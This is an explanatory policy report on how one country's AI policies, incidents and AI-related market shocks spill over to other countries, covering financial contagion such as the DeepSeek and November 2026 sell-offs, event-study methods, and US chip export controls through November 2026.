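# Cross-border spillovers from national AI policies and incidents, and how governments can manage them

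## How one country's AI decisions and accidents affect others

A spillover is an effect of one country's AI policy or AI incident on another country that did not choose it. Economists used the term long before it was applied to AI. The *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, a policy paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines spillovers as shocks that cross borders and traces them to both unplanned events and government policies, including proposed ones. AI produces many spillovers of both kinds because companies in a few countries build the leading systems that people almost everywhere use, the chips come from suppliers in several countries, and investors in one financial centre react quickly to a product launched in another.

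### Policies, incidents and the routes harm takes

Deliberate policies are a more visible source of spillovers than accidents. A government affects people abroad when it restricts exports, subsidises its own firms, or decides whether and how to regulate AI products. Sometimes harm to other countries is close to being the goal. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, examines policies that benefit one country at others' expense. She finds that they appear to help the countries that already have the largest and most established technology firms, and that they are a poor way to build trust.

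In other cases the harm is a by-product. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* lists restricted access to data, requirements to store data within the country and discriminatory investment rules among the side effects of governments' efforts to build up domestic AI. Differences between countries' rules can also do harm. ProMarket, which publishes commentary on competition and regulation, argues that the cost of complying with many regimes can lead AI firms to leave whole markets, and the market a firm leaves need not be the one whose rules changed. A company's product launch is also deliberate, though the state may have done no more than permit it.

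AI incidents are the unplanned source of spillovers. An incident is an event in which the malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour of an AI system causes harm. (A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by chance.) Incidents vary enormously in scale. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) starts with an Australian mayor who considered legal action against OpenAI, the US maker of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and law would apply. The paper's next example is a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available US model and spreads wrong health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The largest incidents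 would be catastrophes that no single state could handle, such as a military AI system starting or escalating a conflict.

Officials usually get more notice of another country's AI policy than of an AI incident there. A policy has an author and usually a date, so other governments can ask for warning, object or bargain before it takes effect. They can't do this with an incident, and even the government of the country where it begins may hear of it late.

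A country's AI decisions and accidents can affect other countries through several transmission channels. Financial markets react to foreign news, as when US chip shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Policies can also disrupt supply chains, and US limits on selling advanced AI chips have caused shortages for Chinese buyers. Through security competition, one government's lax safety policy can weaken another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), notes that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its AI development if it thinks other countries are not adopting comparable ones.

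### Telling a transmitted shock from a shared weakness

When several countries run into trouble in the same week, the trouble has sometimes spread from the first to the rest. A transmitted shock starts in one country and reaches another through a link between them, such as a shipment that fails to arrive or a bank that has lent abroad. The second country can then address the source, by pressing the first to fix the problem, or the link, by holding stocks or buying elsewhere.

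Two countries that never trade with each other can still share a weakness if their hospitals use the same AI model, because a flaw in it will affect both. Cutting ties with the country that was affected first would not help. Someone has to repair the model, and until then each hospital needs another way to work. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it.

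Outages in ordinary software give an idea of how widely an AI failure could spread. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 interrupted email, meetings and the company's AI assistant for users worldwide. Microsoft blamed it partly on a server upgrade. Adding a second AI supplier may offer less protection than expected, because separately developed models appear to process information in similar ways and may have the same vulnerabilities.

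A second-round effect is further harm caused by how other governments, firms or investors react to the first effect. The IMF calls it "spillback" when the reaction hurts the country where the trouble began. In a small, familiar example, AI tools uncover new security flaws, companies rush to patch them, and, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out, the rush can cause new glitches. With second-round effects, the worst damage may occur after the original fault is over. Reliable information and an agreed order of steps will then do more good than another repair.

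The Asian financial crisis shows how much work it takes to tell these apart. Thailand's currency peg collapsed on 2 July 1997, and markets in Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Korea fell in the following months. Baig and Goldfajn (1999), in *Financial Market Contagion in the Asian Crisis*, first looked at trade and found too little to explain the spread, since each of the four countries sent less than 4% of its exports to Thailand. They then measured how closely the markets moved together. The correlation between the Thai and Philippine currencies rose from −0.22 in the first three months, a slight tendency to move in opposite directions, to 0.75 by the winter.

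They reasoned that if markets move together no more during a crisis than in calm times, a common cause or ordinary links explain the movement, and governments should address the source. If the correlation rises sharply, investors' mood or judgement has probably shifted, and measures to calm the markets could help. Correlations rose sharply for currencies and government debt, while the evidence from share prices was mixed. Even where correlations rose, the method could not distinguish panic from a "wake-up call", in which investors reassess existing weaknesses.

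ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about eighty minutes of one another on 3 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to the partners that use the centre. Nothing public confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that the public status pages of three large internet infrastructure companies showed no major failure at the time. The overlap was therefore either a coincidence or the result of a dependency that outsiders cannot see.

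A ministry abroad that relies on one of these services would want to know whether the failures were a coincidence or had a hidden common cause. A backup contract with a second AI company would usually have kept the ministry running if the failures were a coincidence, but the backup would have failed too if they had a common cause. The ministry cannot tell which by watching the outage, so it needs the companies to disclose what their services depend on.

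### Why a government may decline a worthwhile precaution

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the activity that produces it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that an externality can affect a third party directly, with no intervening reaction, which distinguishes it from a second-round effect. Between countries, the problem is also political. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states' actions affect many foreigners who have no part in the decision and no vote on it. A government that counts only losses at home will tend to take too few precautions.

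In a hypothetical example, country A can require its AI companies to run a security check before they release a model. The check would cost A 10 and prevent losses of 6 in A and 9 in country B. If A considers only its own interest, it won't require the check because it would lose 4 overall, even though the two countries together would gain 5.

| Invented example | Result for A | Result for B | Together |
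|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A runs the check, B pays nothing | −4 | +9 | +5 |
| A runs the check, B pays A 6 | +2 | +3 | +5 |

Paying A is the simplest way to change its decision. Any sum between 4 and 9 leaves both countries better off, and they can negotiate the exact amount.

Reciprocity can replace payment if B has a check of its own to offer. Suppose B's numbers mirror A's, so that B's check costs B 10, saves B 6 and saves A 9. If both countries act, each gains 5. A would gain 9 if B ran its check and A skipped its own, but A keeps to the bargain because it expects B would then stop too. Cheating would gain A an extra 4 this year and lose it 5 in every later year. A government that doubts the deal will outlast the next election counts fewer of those later years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes elections disrupting safety policies in this way, as new leaders put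 competitiveness first.

A shared rule could instead penalize any country that skips its check. If the penalty is above 4, A does better by running the check, whatever B does. But states have to agree to such rules. In the original case, where only A has anything to check, the penalty would leave A worse off than having no rule, so A would refuse to sign unless the agreement gave it something else in return.

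Suppose B promises to pay 6 once A has run the check, but A doubts B's word. A gains 2 if B pays and loses 4 if B does not, so A should run the check only if it thinks the chance of payment is better than two in three. If B pays half in advance, a chance better than one in three is enough, though B then risks losing 3 if A doesn't run the check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the same point about companies, which cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Verifying compliance helps, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that this will probably take cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and gives this as one reason for agreements between states.

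Not every spillover is a reason to negotiate. Korinek (2017), in *Currency Wars or Efficient Spillovers?*, argues that cooperation needs an inefficiency to correct, meaning some change that would help one country without hurting another. If A's check saved B only 3, it would cost 10 to save the two countries a combined 9, and A would be right to decline even though B suffers. B may also be able to protect itself. If it could prevent its loss of 9 by spending 3 at home, it should do that before paying A. Complete protection is rarely possible, though. The IMF's *International Policy Coordination* (2013) observes that governments have too few policy tools, given all their goals, to shield themselves fully from other countries' decisions, and that economic spillovers are generally larger in turbulent times.

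### What coordination costs, and the spillovers worth having

Bengio and colleagues describe how AI harms cross borders but do not recommend a policy. AI systems are often built in one country and deployed in others, where they can also cause harm. Without strong international coordination, they write, countries find it harder to deal with the harm they impose on one another, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, governments that lack the capacity to supervise AI, and incompatible national standards.

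Coordination also limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, can involve long negotiations, and makes it harder to adapt rules to local conditions. Bengio and colleagues do not quantify the harm or these drawbacks, so officials have to compare them issue by issue. The think tank CFG uses the same four problems to identify the AI issues that need international handling, and it stresses that many do not. Countries can coordinate without adopting identical rules, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), they need to watch the gaps that open when companies develop a system in one country and deploy it in another.

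Some spillovers are welcome. A cheaper model developed in one country lowers costs for users wherever it is available. Some developers also publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that anyone with a copy can run it. Bengio and colleagues find that this has significant research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with fewer resources. They also warn that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. A government that tries to limit these risks will usually give up some of the benefits.

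Safety research also spreads across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn from a meeting of scientists from several regions, holds that even competitors gain from sharing some of it, including certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. But because countries benefit whether or not they help pay for this research, they may spend too little on it, a concern also raised in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Rivals also have reason to be selective about what they work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival more than oneself, expose national secrets or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm.

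### Who holds which levers

The United States and China have the most leverage. In 2024 the United States produced 64.5% of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, and China produced 24.2%, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. Each government can regulate its own developers and restrict exports, and a direct line between them for reporting AI incidents will work only if both answer it. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, doubts that either will accept binding international limits soon, because the United States can regulate its companies at home and China objects to verification. Durable international governance may therefore come only after a crisis.

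Governments can seldom stop a company abroad from training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. But they control what companies may sell on their territory, which models their hospitals and banks depend on, and what backups those institutions keep. Large markets have influence beyond their borders, and Tran thinks the European Union's AI Act could have this effect. Small countries have more influence when they act together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the IMF noted that similar measures by many smaller economies could have a sizable effect on the world economy. Shared conditions for buying AI services might work the same way.

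AI companies can act fastest. They decide when to release a model, can repair or withdraw one that runs on their own servers, and know about safety problems from development that outsiders may never hear of. But they bear only part of the harm when something goes wrong, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this may leave them with too little incentive to invest in protecting third parties.

International bodies mostly advise, convene and set standards. The IMF can recommend that a member choose a policy less damaging to others, but it cannot require this if the current policy promotes the member's own stability. *Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, analysed 714 policy documents dated up to March 2024 from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD (a policy forum of mostly rich countries) and the NATO military alliance. It found that the four complement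 one another, with the UN contributing norms and a development perspective, the WTO trade mechanisms, the OECD policy expertise and standards, and NATO a security dimension. However, compatible documents are fairly weak evidence of how the organisations would behave in an emergency. None of these roles includes the power to order a company to withdraw a model.

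## Measuring and containing financial shocks from AI news abroad

Share prices usually react first to foreign AI news. An export ban takes weeks to deplete inventories, but investors in Seoul or Tokyo can mark down a chipmaker's shares within minutes of the market opening. Most of these falls do little lasting harm to anyone but the shareholders. Officials need to identify the few that could severely restrict lending or force sound institutions to sell assets, and they have to do so while people still disagree about the cause.

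### How a headline abroad reaches spending at home

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn. If a foreign AI company shows that it can train a good model with far fewer chips, analysts cut their forecasts of chip sales. Chipmakers' shares then fall, as do those of the firms in other countries that supply their memory and testing equipment. This initial fall can happen without panic, and if the new forecasts are right, the new prices are more accurate than the old ones.

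Funds then spread the fall to companies and countries that the news did not concern. Many funds hold the same AI companies, and when clients withdraw money, managers sell whatever they can sell quickly. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, accounts for about half the value of the world's share markets, and that AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500. On those figures, AI companies listed in the US account for roughly a quarter of the world's share value.

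Borrowing can turn a fall in share prices into forced sales. For example, a fund might own $100 million of shares, half of them financed by a loan, and its lender might require the fund's own money to cover at least half their value. If prices drop 10%, the shares are worth $90 million and the loan is still $50 million, so the fund's own money falls to $40 million, less than half. The fund then has to sell $10 million of shares to repay part of the loan, probably on the same day as other funds in the same position. The Bank of England found that hedge funds' borrowing in share markets had risen significantly by mid-2026. Some of these funds also trade government bonds, so losses on AI shares could lead to sales in bond markets too.

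The last step takes months. Households that have lost wealth spend less, and companies that must pay more to borrow postpone investment. Countries that export equipment to AI builders also lose orders. AI investment has supported growth in the United States and parts of East Asia, so a sharp cut would hurt East Asian exporters even if the region's banks were healthy.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

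The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and published the weights. It charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview model. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. An outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cautions that DeepSeek's cost figures came mostly from the company itself and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

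The main fall came several days after the release, between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. By then, outside analyses of the model and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. Asian markets opened first. *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025) reported that the Japanese firm Advantest, which supplies the US chip designer Nvidia, fell by as much as 8.6%, and that a Singapore trust that invests in data centres lost 3.6%. Hong Kong's technology index rose by as much as 2%. Markets in South Korea and Taiwan, both home to large chipmakers, were closed for holidays and could not react until later.

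Nvidia closed 17% lower in New York and lost about $600 billion in market value. The table gives Taboga's figures for that episode and for one in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
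| All world shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | n/a | −35.1% |

Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on 28 January, which still left them nearly 10% below Friday's close. The feared collapse in chip demand did not happen. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Taboga attributes this to people using much more AI as it became cheaper. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models, rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

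Prices may have fallen so far for several reasons. Some of the investors whom Vishnoi and Hsu quoted thought the model weakened the case for heavy spending on AI hardware, while others saw Chinese rivals catching up. The losses fit the first explanation better. Amazon and Meta, which buy huge amounts of computing power, ended slightly higher, and they would probably have fallen if investors had lost faith in American AI generally. The fall may also have been steep because shares were expensive and investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq 100 stood at 27 times expected earnings, against a three-year average of 24, and several large technology companies were about to report their profits. All three explanations could be partly true, and Taboga does not try to estimate how much each contributed.

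In the Kimi K3 episode, US indices fell by almost the same amount as in the DeepSeek episode, but the worst losses in Taboga's comparison were among rival Chinese AI developers. Officials in Seoul and Beijing would have faced quite different problems in the two episodes, despite similar headlines. Kimi K3 came close to the best models in ability but did not offer savings on DeepSeek's scale. Taboga's interpretation is that investors therefore had less reason to doubt demand for chips and more reason to doubt the prospects of other firms selling similar models. Other events may also have affected prices, since investors were already revaluing chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran flared up again in the same days.

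### The sell-off of November 2026

The next big shock came in early November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress and investors feared that data-centre construction would slow. On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, a loss of $2.3 trillion, and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, according to 凤凰网's *美股AI板块重挫引发亚太股市大跌* (2026), a Chinese market report. The expectation of a policy moved prices before the new Congress had met.

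South Korea had the sharpest morning fall in Asia. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that about three minutes after opening, the exchange halted all trading on its main market for 20 minutes, with the KOSPI index down more than 8%. The index closed 6.02% lower. Park's *Black Friday* (2026) reports that the country's two big memory chip makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, lost 10.44% and 6.35%. In China, Shanghai's main index opened 2.11% lower and the technology-heavy ChiNext 4.99% lower. Japan's Nikkei index fell more than 5% during the day, while India largely escaped, according to Moneycontrol's Hindi-language report *अमेरिका में गिरावट की आंधी* (2026).

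European shares fell sharply the same day and remained weak through the month. On 20 November, the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies, reached its lowest level since May, according to *Europa-Schluss* (2026), a German-language market report. The *Europa-Schluss* (2026) report of 25 November attributed a further low to AI shares.

Market reporters disagreed about how much of this was due to AI news. On 6 November the news agency dpa-AFX published two accounts of the fall in European shares. *European Shares Slide As AI Spending Worries Mount* (2026) attributes it to the Democrats' victory, while *European Stocks Tumble On AI Regulation Fears* (2026) attributes it to the prospect of tighter rules from the Trump administration and also mentions company news. US unemployment claims, which came in below every economist's forecast, may also have contributed, since strong job figures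 can lower share prices by making investors expect higher interest rates. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the autumn's volatility to a mixture of conflict in the Middle East, worries about government debt and repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

Comparing losses across industries helps narrow down the cause. Higher interest rates or energy prices should hurt many industries at once. On 6 November, China's heavy losses were in communications equipment, chips and computer hardware, while its bank and insurance shares rose. Memory-chip makers led the fall in Korea. This points to AI as the main reason for that day's pattern in Asia. It is weaker evidence that AI explains the size of the fall, because medicine and precious-metal shares also fell in China. The case that AI alone caused the slide later in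 November is weaker still.

### Event studies and where they go wrong

Economists try to do this sorting with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, using a period before the news. They then predict how it should have moved on the day and subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift, often close to zero, and β is how strongly it responds to the market. For example, if a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5, and the market falls 2%, the share should fall 3%. If it falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2%. Most studies report the cumulative abnormal return, which is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

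An event study that predicts each share's return from the market's return assumes that the news did not move the market itself. AI news now often does, because AI companies make up so much of the index. Suppose some news cuts every AI share by 8% and leaves all others unchanged. If AI companies make up half the index, the market falls 4%. An AI share with a β of 1.4 has a predicted fall of 5.6%, so its estimated abnormal return is only −2.4%, less than a third of the true effect. An unaffected company with a β of 0.6 has a predicted fall of 2.4%, so it appears to have gained 2.4%. Using an index without AI companies reduces the problem, and analysts should in any case report raw returns alongside abnormal returns. They also need to account for time zones, because Tokyo and Seoul close before New York opens and their reaction to US news appears a day late.

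*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) used the method to look for companies that gained from DeepSeek. Its main sample was 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao classed a company as exposed if generative AI came up on at least one of its quarterly investor calls in 2023 or 2024, and 733 companies met this test. From 21 to 28 January 2025, cumulative abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher for exposed companies than for the others. A separate group of AI developers and hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

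Zhao tried to rule out other explanations. Companies that had talked about tariffs showed no similar gain, and neither did the AI-exposed companies in the days before the release. The advantage also grew over the following month, so it was probably more than a few days' excitement. A gain is plausible, because a cheap model should help the firms that use AI, but Zhao's estimate of $200 billion is less certain. It multiplies 1.2% by the exposed companies' total value, but the 1.2% is a gap between two groups, and part of a gap can come from the other group doing worse. The comparison also only partly removes the distortion from a falling index. If companies that discuss AI normally swing more with the market, the method would have predicted larger falls for them and made their actual performance look better than it was.

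Results for Chinese shares are less stable. Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* examined 152 AI-related companies on mainland exchanges, using the CSI 300 index to predict their returns. Cumulative abnormal returns averaged +5.9% from the release date to the tenth trading day after it. Suppliers of computing power gained 15.1%, while their American counterparts lost value.

Li then repeated the calculation with a broader index, the CSI 1000. The gain over the same days shrank from 5.9% to 1.1%, and the twenty-day result went from a gain of 3.6% to a loss of 4.2%. Li concludes that the direction of the results held up, but the twenty-day result changed sign. If the companies in the broader index were rising for other reasons, much of the original 5.9% had little to do with DeepSeek. The statistical tests also count each company once for every day in the window, which turns 152 companies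 into 1,672 observations and makes the averages look more precise than they are. A finance ministry should ask for an event study's result under at least two benchmarks before it quotes a figure.

### What a larger fall could cost

For most governments, the first useful calculation is much simpler. Anyone who knows a fund's holdings can work out its direct loss from a fall in AI shares. For example, a hypothetical national pension system might have $100 billion in assets, including $12 billion in AI shares. If those shares fall 25%, the system loses $3 billion, or 3% of its assets.

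A second-round effect could add to this loss. If funds that borrowed to buy AI shares have to sell other assets, and this lowers the value of the pension system's $40 billion of other shares by 5%, the system loses a further $2 billion. That brings its total loss to 5% of its assets. The government might then ask employers to pay more into the system, leaving them less to spend on wages and equipment. An official who checked only the AI holdings would miss two-fifths of the loss and the effect on employers.

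The Bank of England modelled a much larger shock in July 2026. In its hypothetical scenario, investors lose confidence that AI will deliver the productivity and profits they had expected. The shock starts in the United States, where shares fall 45% over six quarters. Credit spreads (the extra interest companies pay compared with safe borrowers) rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens persistently. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Credit spreads account for about half of that fall and share prices for about 36%, even though UK share indices contain relatively few AI companies. AI news abroad can therefore hurt a country that owns hardly any AI shares, because its companies borrow in markets that react to the same news.

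The Bank found this survivable. UK banks had already come through stress tests severe enough to cover it, and the Bank thought a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten the UK financial system directly. In the scenario, though, US and UK government bond markets kept working well, and the consequences could have been more significant if they had come under pressure. The 2.2-point estimate is also only for Britain. Korea and Taiwan sell much of the hardware and would lose export orders as well as cheap credit, so a similar shock could hurt them more.

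AI companies' debts have kept growing since the Bank ran that scenario. In its November report, the Bank warns that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one place more likely to spread to another. According to the Bank's figures in EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that build data centres on the largest scale, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of the world total for borrowers with sound credit ratings. Their potential exposure, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy, was slightly above $4 trillion, which is a total of commitments rather than a forecast of losses.

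Three weeks after the fall of 5 November, the Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had held up, although lower-rated AI borrowers were paying wider credit spreads. This is evidence of resilience, but no large AI borrower had defaulted, so the autumn did not test the credit channel that causes most of the harm in the July scenario.

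### Which tools help, and with what

Regulators have to run stress tests before a shock happens. A regulator sets out a bad scenario, works out what banks would lose, and can require the weak ones to hold more capital. A country can also reuse an existing test, as the Bank did for its AI scenario, by checking whether the new shock is milder than one its banks have already withstood in a test. Bank stress tests are limited, though, because much AI lending now happens outside banks. The OECD estimated that the share of private credit (loans that funds make directly to companies) going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The Bank is running a separate exercise on how stress would spread through private markets, and regulators elsewhere could do the same for the funds they supervise.

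Measuring and containing these shocks depends on knowing who holds AI investments. Regulators can require banks, insurers and pension funds to report their AI shares and loans, including those they hold through other funds. The hardest exposure to track is borrowing that AI companies keep off their own balance sheets, for instance by having a separate company own a data centre and take out the loan. A pension fund may own part of that loan without recognising it as an AI investment. Reports also arrive weeks late, and a national regulator often has no right to demand them from a fund abroad. Even a rough annual survey would help a ministry identify the few institutions to contact first.

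Once prices are falling, an exchange can halt trading. Korea's halt began after the index had stayed at least 8% below the previous close for one minute, and traders could then cancel orders but not place new ones. A halt gives people time to check the news and find the money to meet lenders' demands. But it doesn't change the news, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it starts. Trading also continues elsewhere. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares were already falling on an overnight trading system before New York opened. The KOSPI ended 6 November above its level at the halt, but we can't tell from one case whether the halt helped.

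If the main danger is that banks stop lending, regulators can release capital buffers, the extra capital that banks build up in calm times. The UK rate for one such buffer is 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets. Releasing it lets banks absorb losses and keep lending. This addresses credit, the largest part of the harm in the Bank's scenario, but doesn't help companies that depend on bond markets or private funds.

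Central-bank currency lines relieve shortages of foreign currency, usually dollars. The US Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in exchange for that bank's own currency, and the two reverse the swap later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to local banks, which can then repay what they owe without selling assets in a rush. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and the central banks of Canada, England, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland made their temporary lines permanent. Korea, which had some of the worst losses in November 2026, received temporary lines in 2008 and 2020 but was not part of that arrangement, so it could not count on having one. Currency lines also only provide loans, so they would not restore the wealth of a pension fund that had lost 5% of its assets.

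The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Members share information about growing risks. For each of the largest international banks, the home regulator and the main foreign regulators meet in a crisis management group to plan how they would handle the bank's failure. These arrangements would help in an AI shock because the right officials already know one another and have agreed how to share confidential information. But the Board's decisions do not legally bind its members, and a country may have no seat in a bank's group if the local branch is a small part of the bank's business, even when that branch is very important to the country. The groups also plan for the failure of particular financial firms, so they do not cover a technology company that cannot repay its bondholders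 in a dozen countries. The company's home government would have to decide whom to contact.

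## Preparing for export controls and supply disruption

Officials have more time to respond to a supply cut-off than to a fall in share prices, because they can look for a replacement or negotiate while inventories last. But building new supply takes months or years, so they have to do most of the useful preparation before the cut-off. In AI hardware, cut-offs are often caused by export controls, government restrictions on selling specified goods, software or knowledge abroad. These controls regularly hurt countries they do not target.

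### Where the AI hardware chain can break

AI hardware crosses many borders before anyone uses it. Refiners turn ore into gallium, germanium and rare earths, which go into electronic components and into the magnets and lasers of industrial machinery. Toolmakers build the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chip designers send their plans to manufacturers, as Nvidia does to TSMC in Taiwan, for example. TSMC makes the processors and mounts them beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Data-centre operators then install the chips and rent out computing time over the internet. A Brazilian hospital that uses a cloud AI service depends on all these steps even if it never imports a chip.

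A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. In the table, the rare-earth share comes from the International Energy Agency and the gallium share from the US Geological Survey. The other shares are industry estimates from 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|
| Refining rare earths for magnets | China, about 91% in 2024 | China |
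| Primary gallium | China, about 99% in 2024 | China |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, the only seller | Netherlands, United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | South Korea, United States |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, well over half of the computing power sold | United States |
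| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, just over 60% | United States |

The United States has some control over several steps in chip production that take place in other countries. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American tools or software can fall under US export law, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. ASML's machines also contain American parts.

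Supply cut-offs take effect at different speeds. An operator that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, though it can't expand. A chip factory that runs out of a mineral or gas may have to stop within weeks. A cloud customer can lose service on the day the provider closes the account, because nobody can stockpile rented computing time.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

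In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions of its chips for Chinese customers. South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix needed American permission to keep equipping their factories in China.

The next round of export controls, in October 2023, was meant to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law bulletin *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. It covered many of the slower chips and extended licensing to dozens of countries from which chips might reach China, including the Gulf states. Sellers also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from other owners, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026)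 describes how they turned to South-East Asia to do so.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. Close allies could import computing power freely, while most other countries, including some members of the European Union, faced caps. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

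That September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it. China retaliated with new mineral controls, and both sides then backed off. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. A truce between the two governments does not by itself change a US regulation, so after that date exporters can treat the rule as suspended only if a newer notice extends the suspension.

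In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen remote users. The bureau kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company might find it easier to get H200s for Shanghai than for Malaysia. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they still needed licences for those sites. *Enforcement pause has limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces that requirement to November 2023.

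### The restrictions of November 2026

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. They also need one to send them to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

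"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit, and the largest AI data centres have many thousands. The limit applies to the combined total of networked data centres that work as one. The control also applies if an operator finds Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

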